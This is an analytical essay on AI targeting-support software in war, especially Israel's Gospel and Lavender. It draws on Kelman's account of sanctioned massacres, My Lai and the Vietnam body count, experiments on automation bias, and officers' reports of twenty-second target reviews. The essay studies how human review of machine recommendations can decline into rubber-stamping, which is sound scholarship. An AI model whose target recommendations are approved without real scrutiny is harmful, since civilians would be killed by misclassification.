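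Renic and Schwarz object to "intensified systematization", violence in which calculation, classification and optimization become paramount. They do not object to every system, since armies have always had procedures and the laws of war are fixed rules. They argue from history that intensified systematization degrades both the targets and the people who kill them. It degrades targets by sorting them into fixed categories and suppressing the individual differences that might show that someone should not die. In the Second Boer War, for instance, the British swept the country for guerrillas as if hunting game, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out the civilians as well. Such violence degrades the killers through Kelman's three processes. Autonomous weapons can find targets only by classifying data, so Renic and Schwarz conclude that these weapons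 systematize violence in this way by design and will do both kinds of damage.

"Paramount" is a matter of degree, and the article gives no way to tell when a system has passed the threshold. The law also requires soldiers to classify people as combatants or civilians, so classification cannot be the whole problem. Renic and Schwarz's better point concerns what happens when the category is wrong or too broad. There is nearly always some doubt about who a person is and whether he is liable to attack. That doubt gives a soldier room to hold back, and they argue that an autonomous weapon cannot use that room.

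In Renic and Schwarz's account, each of Kelman's processes takes a technological form. The machine replaces Kelman's superior officer as the authority. Operators don't have to be ordered to trust it. They defer to it because it seems neutral and superior and because they rarely understand how it reached its result. Renic and Schwarz connect this deference with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which they expect to affect commanders as well as operators.

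They find routinization in the operator's job, which is a narrow task with a limited view, and in the organization, where designers, programmers and the people who set the parameters each contribute a part. Dehumanization follows from how the software represents the world. An image classifier receives an array of numbers for brightness and color and returns a category with a percentage. A man may become a target because he statistically resembles other targets, regardless of what he has done or intends to do.

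The argument is weak where it moves from the target to the operator. A classifier has no concept of a person, but that affects an operator only if she begins to see people the way the classifier represents them. Renic and Schwarz cite the American drone program as evidence that this happens. An intelligence source told a reporter that analysts stopped using a hunted man's name and that he became "just a 'selector'", a term for the identifier they were tracking. Yet although their argument is about the people who do the killing, Renic and Schwarz make a large concession in a footnote, granting that dehumanization in the drone program worked mainly at the level of policy rather than combat and that many accounts stress how intimate and distressing the work was.

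### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War is their most useful case, because it involved neither AI nor a plan of extermination. Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became secretary of defense, believed that with enough data the military could make war rational and controllable. His planners assumed that more enemy deaths would bring victory, so the military measured its success by the "body count" of enemy dead.

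Troops therefore had a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and many people counted as suspects. The historian Nick Turse, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, wrote that everyone in a conical hat or the loose clothes Americans called "black pajamas" was a potential adversary. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said the system led to "a real incentivizing of death". Estimates of violent deaths among Vietnamese soldiers and civilians range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million, a wide range partly because nobody fully counted the innocent people killed.

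In Kelman and Hamilton's study of My Lai, the body count plays a part in all three processes. Officers could infer from it what their superiors wanted, and Kelman and Hamilton think it was "not totally bizarre" for Calley to believe that he was raising his count as a good officer should. The count also turned killing into output, as people in the bureaucracy came to see victims as figures to enter in the reports on which their own promotions depended. And since the military commonly counted any Vietnamese it killed as Viet Cong, villagers could be classed as enemies because they had been killed. The official result for My Lai was 128 Viet Cong killed and three weapons captured. So few weapons among so many dead should have made someone ask who the dead were. Some commanders also had firsthand reports from a helicopter pilot who had protested during the killing, but the army recorded a victory.

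An AI targeting unit could easily repeat the mistake made in Vietnam if its commanders judged it by the number of targets it produced. But the harm in Vietnam came from a measure of success and a loose definition of the enemy, both of which people chose. An army could impose both on analysts who work from paper files, and it could give analysts AI software without imposing either.

The killing at My Lai also involved anger. The day before, the company had held a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap, and many of the men wanted revenge. Kelman and Hamilton think the anger was mostly a result of the killing, because being angry helped the soldiers explain to themselves what they were doing. Even if they are right, My Lai combined a cold policy with enraged troops, so the case cannot show the effect of coldness alone.

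Renic and Schwarz deny any moral equivalence with the Nazi camps, and they add in their conclusion that the violence of autonomous weapons is not morally close to the mass killing of the twentieth century. They claim only "an echo" of it. This modest claim is fair, but it weakens the argument, because the less the new case resembles the old ones, the less we can infer from them about how it will turn out.

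### From autonomous weapons to Gospel

In December 2023, after a magazine reported that Israel was using Gospel to generate targets in Gaza, Renic and Schwarz extended their argument to the system. A team of operators, lawyers and other officials decides whether to attack the targets Gospel proposes, but Renic and Schwarz argue that these people probably do not know what data the system used, how its success was measured or what the latest update changed. They add that people working with a machine under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction, and that Israel favored Gospel because it greatly sped up target production. Their essay then restates Kelman's three processes in general terms but does not trace how each would work among Gospel's users.

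Some of the earlier argument also applies to decision support. Software classifies people in the same way whether a weapon or an officer acts on the result, although this point fits Lavender, which scores people, better than Gospel, which marks buildings. Decision support also divides the work, and may involve more people than autonomous weapons do, since analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots can each handle part of a strike.

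Other premises of the case against autonomous weapons do not apply to decision support. If a supervisor is distracted, an autonomous weapon's attack goes ahead, but a strike that needs her approval does not happen. *Crimes of Dispassion* also conceded that people constantly fall short of good moral judgment in war, but argued that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they lack the capacity for such judgment altogether. Analysts have that capacity, so critics of decision support must compare analysts who use the software with those who work without it. That requires evidence about how operators treat recommendations, and Kahn and colleagues point out that there has been little behavioral research on automation bias in military settings.

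Of Kelman's three processes, authorization needs the most modification to fit AI targeting. Kelman's authority is someone who can give an order, punish a refusal and take the blame. Calley told the court that a soldier who refused an order in the face of the enemy could be put to death. Software has no such power over an analyst, and relying on its accuracy is different from obeying it. For example, a navigator who trusts a faulty chart makes a factual mistake but does not surrender her moral judgment.

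In the 2026 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu tries to close this gap by predicting that soldiers will trust an AI system more after each success, until they take its suggestions as they would the orders of a seasoned veteran. They would then feel that they had no other option, and would not feel personally responsible. This prediction about habit is plausible, but Güneysu's own evidence suggests a simpler explanation. He quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham's report that the Israeli army gave officers "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. If the report is right, the officers had authorization in Kelman's original sense, from their superiors.

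Experts on law and AI warfare interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also attributed the killing in Gaza to concerted human decisions. Kelman's account fits decision-support software quite well if commanders provide the authority and approve in bulk the targets the software supplies. But the account then gives less reason to reject the software, because commanders could withdraw the blanket approval and keep the system.

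Güneysu also applies Kelman to "signature strikes", American drone attacks on unidentified people whose behavior matched a pattern associated with terrorism. People made the final decisions, often with several of them watching the same video, and still attacked weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Güneysu argues from this that weapons with no human in the process will do worse. The strikes are more relevant to decision-support systems, since people approved each one, but they are evidence of error. A crew that mistakes a wedding for a meeting of fighters may have taken its moral duties seriously and been wrong about the facts.

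His other evidence comes from the conduct of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, including reports that they mocked the dead and filmed the demolition of buildings as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. He sees this as an early sign of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. But people who celebrate destruction are not dispassionate, and nothing in these reports connects the soldiers with targeting software. Güneysu also cites the imbalance between the two sides, the army's culture and its rules of engagement, and writes that further research must establish how much of the dehumanization is due to AI. He is less careful about history when he describes killing by autonomous weapons as "not different from" the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy, an equivalence that Renic and Schwarz explicitly denied.

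### What the historical cases can establish

Historical parallels can suggest a mechanism, but they are a poor way to measure how strong it is. Someone who knows about the body count, for example, will look at how an army rewards its targeting staff, which they might not otherwise have thought to do. But Kelman, Renic and Schwarz chose their cases because something terrible happened in them. To estimate the risk, one would also have to find out how common it is for armies to divide the work, use categories and keep counts without their soldiers losing restraint.

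Kelman's cases also differ from most targeting in who is killed and why. Kelman and Hamilton write that sanctioned massacres tend to happen under policies that are at least implicitly genocidal, against people who have not threatened their killers. Soldiers need a great deal of help to overcome their inhibitions in such circumstances. An analyst who approves a strike on a fighter planning an attack has an ordinary military reason to do so, so her approval is no sign that anything has weakened her restraint. Weakened restraint would show in how she handles doubtful files and expected civilian deaths.

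Psychologists have tested the third process, dehumanization, more directly, though they studied attitudes to violence rather than targeting staff. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* describes research in which American respondents who rated foreign civilians lower on human qualities tended to favor drone strikes abroad more. Seeing terrorists as less human did not predict support for strikes against them. The researchers explain that people want terrorists to suffer, and only a human being can be guilty. If operators are similar, dehumanization would do more to make them accept the deaths of bystanders than to make them willing to strike the intended target.

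It is also uncertain whether software dehumanizes people in the sense that psychologists study. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) define dehumanization in *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization* as an explicit and blatant denial of an outgroup's humanity, and note that it often comes mixed with intense dislike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Lushenko's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025), warns of something different: weapons that reduce people "to data points". An analyst who reads a score has not denied that the man is human, though she may not be thinking about it. A detailed file could restore some of the identity that Kelman thought victims lose, as the message to his brother might have done.

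My Lai also shows how differently people can behave under the same pressures. Private Paul Meadlo cried as he fired into a group of villagers. Private James Dursi, standing next to him, refused to shoot. The helicopter pilot who had protested, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the Vietnamese. Thompson ranked below Calley but was outside his chain of command, so under Kelman's theory we would expect him to find it easier to resist. He was also further away than the men who were shooting, and he could see the whole hamlet from the air. An army could deliberately create a position like Thompson's by giving an officer outside the targeting unit a view of the entire strike and the power to stop it.

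## Why operators defer to the machine's recommendation

Software lacks the authority behind what Kelman calls authorization, but analysts may still defer to it because of how its recommendations look and the burden of rejecting them.

A target score looks like a measurement, although people chose the data behind it and the threshold that makes someone a target. If a colleague recommended a target, an operator would know whether he tended to exaggerate or wanted a promotion, but she can't form that kind of opinion about a number. In the British Post Office scandal, 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted after a faulty accounting system, which did not contain AI, showed money missing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that users of the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the software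 was faulty.

Mara usually cannot see how the software arrived at the score. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Mara can check a claim about one photograph by opening it, but if the claim comes from comparing months of phone records with those of thousands of other people, she has no practical way to check it before the recommendation expires.

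An operator can accept a recommendation with one click, but rejecting it takes more work and requires a reason. In one version of Mara's case, the menu of reasons for rejecting a target lists only identification errors, so she can't select her actual reason. Rejecting a target is also risky. If she approves the strike and the man was a civilian, she can point to the score, but if she rejects it and he later kills someone, she can point only to her own judgment. However, people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, a well-known finding that Kahn and colleagues note in their study of West Point cadets, and this may push her toward rejection. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether her commanders ask her to explain rejections, approvals or both.

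The software is designed partly to save effort. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that lighten people's mental load also encourage them to hand over judgments they should make themselves. Operators can also come to confirm recommendations out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting with obscure error messages, and its operators had to press P to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

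### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People show automation bias when they use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. An early definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, describes this as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

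This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Mara would make this error if the software failed to detect a family in the house and she didn't look for one. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, such as if the software labeled a baker as a fighter and Mara approved the strike.

The opposite of deferring to a machine is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

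Some of the clearest evidence on both kinds of error comes from medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6 percent. When the software gave no alert about an error, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people who worked without it, apparently because they thought the software was checking and so checked less themselves. Critics of targeting software need this kind of comparison between people doing the same work with and without the software. The result of this experiment supports them only in cases where the software is wrong.

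Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS, which has similar capabilities. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training emphasized rote drills over judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and a person confirmed the engagement.

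The Navy taught its crews to be skeptical of AEGIS and gave several sailors the job of identifying each aircraft. In 1988 one of those crews, aboard the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The West Point study treats this as people rejecting a correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say more cautiously that the crew, under extreme stress, did not seem to recognize the information. On either account, the passengers would have lived if the crew had relied more on the machine.

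### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how far people would follow worthless advice from a machine. They ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and again with 423 Americans online. They told participants that they were directing an armed drone, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do.

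In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

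When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is below chance. This can happen because a robot that disagrees at random with someone who is usually right will usually be wrong, so participants would have done much better by ignoring it.

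Participants did not know that the advice was random. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85, and anyone who believes a partner is better at a task should often defer to it. But they were wrong to believe this, because they had seen no evidence that the robot was good at the task, and a competent partner would not have disagreed with them half the time. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues infer that participants were at least partly trusting the robot's competence and not simply deferring to it as an authority.

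Two other findings bear on targeting software. The robot's human features made little difference. A humanlike robot with a face and gestures changed people's minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements, and a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box did so in 65.1 percent. In the laboratory, participants who changed their answers were no more confident afterward than before, at about 49 on a 100-point scale. They deferred to the robot while still unsure it was right, which is close to what the critics fear.

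The experiments are less informative about how soldiers behave. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Participants had to guess from a faint memory, with no file to consult, so they had little to weigh against the robot's opinion. They were also less willing to change their answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so they resisted advice to kill more than advice to spare. Because nobody received advice from a human, the experiments cannot show that people defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague.

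### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues did include human advice in their experiment. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 future US Army officers, all cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with at most ten seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. To measure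 automation bias, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the second row are low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, which is still a gap of about two to one.

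The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds included AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system.

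The result counts against the critics even without the figures on aversion. Renic and Schwarz expect automation bias to affect both operators and commanders. Yet the cadets, the participants most like future operators, seldom followed wrong advice, even though they had only seconds to identify each aircraft. They also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which would be surprising if a machine's apparent neutrality gave it special authority. They sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not.

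But identifying an aircraft is very different from approving a strike. Nobody died in the scenario, no commander was waiting for an answer, and the cadets had not been doing the work for months. They could check the advice against a guide, whereas an analyst often cannot check a score. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. The danger in Mara's case is closer to an error of omission. She may pass over the message to the brother because the software does not mark it as important.

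It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The surveys took place three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time, which Kahn and colleagues accept explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI. The cadets came from one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Cadets were also more accurate during practice, at 77 percent against 52 percent, though the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers think military education and training with AI may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. Comparing cadets who had received the training with cadets who had not would be a better test.

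Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise only partly protects people from deferring to a machine's wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Doctors have made such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases.

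The radiologists had seen the system succeed ten times in a row, while the cadets had no such record. An operator whose software has performed well for months is in this respect more like the radiologists. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. So improving a system may make its remaining errors harder to catch, although there will be fewer of them.

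### Why a high approval rate proves little

The share of recommendations that operators approve is a poor guide to whether they defer too much, though it is often the only figure outsiders have. Suppose software produces a list of 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are people it has misidentified, and three operators each review the list. The first catches every error and approves everyone else. The second has grown suspicious of the software and rejects one target in ten at random. The third approves everything. The first two have approval rates of about 90 percent, but the second has approved about 90 of the misidentified people.

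| Operator | Approved | Correct targets approved | Misidentified people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Random rejecter | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Rubber-stamper | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

If a list is 90 percent accurate, an operator who checks it perfectly will approve 90 percent of the names, so that approval rate alone does not show deference. An operator who rejects 10 percent of the names at random has the same approval rate but, on a list of 1,000, approves about 90 people who should not be there. Only a rate above 90 percent would show that errors were getting through, and drawing that conclusion requires knowing how accurate the list was. Outsiders seldom know this, and the military may not either.

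An army could learn more by putting known errors into the target list during exercises and counting how many its operators catch. It could also have a second team assess a sample of targets without seeing the software's recommendation. Records of how long operators spent and which documents they opened would help, though opening a document doesn't show that an operator thought about it.

All these methods test whether the operator gets the facts right. The software identified Mara's man correctly, so he would be among the 900. An operator who checked identities perfectly would approve the strike on him without asking whether his wish to surrender was a reason to wait.

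### Factual mistakes and surrendered moral judgment

Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, counts automation bias among the ways decision-support software may undermine moral agency. The connection is indirect. An operator who mistakes a baker for a fighter because she trusts the software has made a factual error. She surrenders her moral judgment only if she defers to the recommendation on whether the man should die, and she can do that even when the information in his file is correct.

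The drone and aircraft experiments measure only factual judgment. Holbrook and colleagues told participants to kill enemies and spare civilians, so participants did not have to make a moral decision and only had to remember a symbol. The West Point task did not involve a decision to use force. Deferring to the machine on facts could still lead operators to defer to it on moral questions, because an analyst who accepts a label without opening the file will not see anything in it that might trouble her. Neither experiment tests whether this happens.

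In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a moral choice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through exercises in a simulated command center with an adviser that helped with intelligence and checked targets. The researchers randomly assigned a robot adviser to 41 cadets and a human adviser to the other 21. Afterward, each cadet considered a hypothetical war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about four million.

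The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human adviser (10 of 21). Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice, and nearly all the others ended with one that was more protective of civilians.

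Of the three sets of results, these come closest to what the critics describe. The cadets had seen the approximate death tolls from the beginning, so the adviser gave them no new facts, yet nearly half changed a choice about millions of lives and most then changed it again, which doesn't look like settled moral judgment. But each recommendation also came with a reason, and a person who changes her mind for a good reason is exercising moral agency. Many cadets explained their choices by the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians, and no more than 8 percent of the explanations at either stage amounted to following the adviser's orders. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cadets' values shifted or whether they were following an adviser they trusted.

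The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. And with only 62 cadets, it could have missed a moderate difference between the effects of robot and human advice. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a machine undermines moral judgment more than a human adviser does. It also shows that what people say about trusting machines can be misleading. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and several others expressed similar doubts, but the group advised by the robot changed its choices as often as the group advised by the human.

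None of the three experiments measured how responsible participants felt for the outcome, which researchers in Belgium have studied separately.

### Training and interface design

Training against automation bias seems to work best when people experience the machine failing. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl et al., 2023) reviews experiments on industrial process control in which participants who trained with a system that made errors relied on it less afterward. The paper also reports a new experiment with software that ranks job applicants. Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked the applications more thoroughly. Those who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not, although an earlier flight-simulator study had found that making people responsible for their performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Perhaps a sentence in the instructions does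 not make people expect to answer for a mistake.

Adding a second person may not reduce deference to the machine. In a flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues discuss, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If the same holds for targeting, requiring several people to approve a strike provides less protection than it appears to, especially if they all see the same recommendation.

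Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing the recommendation only to operators who ask for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiments had already given their own answer, with no time limit, before they received the robot's, and most of them still changed it when the two differed. Committing to an answer is probably not enough when people have little evidence for it. An analyst who has written down what she found in the file, and why it matters, might be less likely to defer.

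*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining how the software reached its recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is useful if it points the operator to evidence she can check, such as a photograph or the original message, but a plausible paragraph about why a man is dangerous may only make the recommendation more persuasive.

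Any of these measures can go too far and teach operators to distrust the software, so that they may reject correct warnings that a target is civilian. The measures also can't correct a commander's policy. If procedures require staff to trust the system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures, as Kahn and colleagues note, and training the staff won't fix the problem.

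Most of the remedies researchers have tested are meant to catch factual errors. For moral choices, Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing values together instead of a single recommendation. Mara's screen would then show the man's contacts with fighters beside his message about surrendering. The system's designers would first have to treat a wish to surrender as something an operator needs to see.

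## How speed and routine crowd out moral questions

An operator can know that the software makes mistakes and still approve almost everything it recommends, because the queue is long and her commander wants results. This is partly what Kelman called routinization. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that war is now "under the sway of workflow efficiency".

When software produces more targets, commanders may begin to judge a unit by how many it gets through. Officers would then have less time for each target, until reviewing one meant little more than checking that nothing was obviously wrong with it. No step makes the next one inevitable, since an army could assign more reviewers as the list grew, or judge them by the errors they caught. Operators would mainly lose the chance to use their judgment. Mara might still see why the message to the brother matters, if she had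 time to open it.

### When the targets stopped running out

Before Israel had Gospel, its air force could run out of targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Some recalled that no targets of military value remained after ten days of bombing in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Official figures in the article show how much the pace rose in 2023.

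| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

When the target list is empty, commanders have to stop or decide how to go on. This gives them an occasion to think, though nobody intended it as a moral safeguard. Gospel refilled the list quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished.

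Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that at times the army had created only 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its new system produced 100 a day in 2021. This comparison exaggerates the software's contribution. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014, so 50 a year can't have been its usual wartime rate. Kochavi called the system a machine, but the targeting division he was describing also had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If only 200 of them worked on targets, each pair would have one target a day, which should leave plenty of time to study the file.

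A source who worked in that division remembered it differently, saying the staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and had no time to look into them deeply. "It really is like a factory," the source said, adding that the staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If that is right, much of the haste came from how their superiors measured their work. Commanders could have changed the measure and kept the same tools, as they could have with the body count in Vietnam. But the software made it much easier to generate more targets, which probably made the number of targets a more tempting measure.

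Commanders had also settled the question of how many civilian deaths were acceptable before any officer opened a file. Five sources said that the file on a private home stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. When the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with an expected toll of five or fewer civilians. A security official who had worked on earlier campaigns said that an attack on a house with an expected toll of five used to get approval only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

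Under a standing limit like this, the officer compares the expected number of deaths with the number allowed. Someone has decided that five deaths are acceptable for a whole class of targets, without knowing who the five people are. The limit is a clearer example of a moral question being crowded out than a short review time is, because even an officer with an hour to spare would not need to ask whether the deaths are acceptable.

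### Twenty seconds for each name

For *‘Lavender’* (2024), Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill in Gaza. He gave their accounts to The Guardian before he published, so the newspaper's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) contains more of what they said but does not independently confirm it.

Sources told The Guardian that in earlier wars, officers discussed whether to mark a person as a target and a legal adviser then signed off. Fortune (2024) notes that the army had reserved assassination for senior Hamas members it had assessed thoroughly. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, the army began treating men of any rank in Hamas's military wing as potential targets, and commanders wanted a constant supply. One officer recalled being shouted at to "bring us more targets".

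The army checked a random sample of Lavender's results, concluded that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and approved it for widespread use. At one stage the system listed as many as 37,000 men. If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 of them were on it by mistake.

One officer described reviewing dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each. The main check was whether the target was a man. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) explains that the procedure was to treat any woman on the list as an error and to assume that the men belonged there. Such a check can catch a fighter's wife who was using his phone, but not a male baker who bought the phone from him.

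The length of the queue probably doesn't explain why the reviews were so short. Reviewing ninety targets at 20 seconds each takes half an hour. At five minutes each, it would take seven and a half hours, about one person's working day. The officer probably had other duties, but an army that wanted five-minute reviews could have found people to do them.

Another officer gave a reason for the short reviews. For a junior militant, the officer said, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", so the army accepted that it would sometimes attack the wrong person. The army apparently thought that getting such a decision right was worth twenty seconds of an officer's time. Whoever decided this made a moral judgment about thousands of people at once and left the reviewing officers very little to judge.

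The officers had different feelings about the work. The one who spent 20 seconds on each target claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", a bleak description that suggests the officer had noticed the lack of human judgment. Another, who had lost people on October 7 like everyone else in the unit, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," this officer said. "And that made it easier."

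A third officer described not caring if something prevented an attack and going straight to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting. This account comes closest to what the critics predict, since the officer attributes the indifference to the supply of targets: "Because of the system, the targets never end."

Some officers also had doubts. One felt a "dissonance" between colleagues' frustration that Israel was not attacking enough and seeing, at the end of a day, another thousand dead, most of them civilians. Another said that nobody had thought about how people would live in Gaza after the war. Interviews given months afterward can't establish whether the officers had no room for these questions during the working day and returned to them later, had them all along and carried on regardless, or came to them only once the death toll was known.

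Goodfriend (2024), in *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools*, interviewed a reservist she calls Isaac, who spent the first months of the war at an intelligence base. His superiors encouraged him to use lists generated by algorithms. He said he typed a name into the software and scrolled through the results, as in an ordinary search engine, and he compared this to looking up a friend on social media. His account supports the point about routine, because a familiar task gives a person little reason to stop and think, but it is weaker evidence about speed. Isaac and Abraham's sources are all anonymous, so readers can't tell whether he was one of them.

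### Israel's denial and a later correction

The Israeli military rejected much of this. In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was only a database, not a list of people confirmed as targets. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category.

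A military spokesman added that the database was meant to aid human analysis, not replace it. UPI (2024) found the distinction between a database and a target list hard to follow, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members would be a list of potential targets. The military does not seem to deny the scale of the work. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military's own public statements described using digital tools to produce targets in large numbers.

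The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a target could still be following a rule to examine each one independently, especially if nobody has said what an examination involves. But the accounts do conflict about the rules themselves. Abraham's sources said that they did not have to look at the raw intelligence and that the army approved civilian deaths up to a set number in advance, and the IDF's statement contradicts both claims. The IDF's written directives and the orders that officers received in October 2023 would help settle this, but Israel has not published them.

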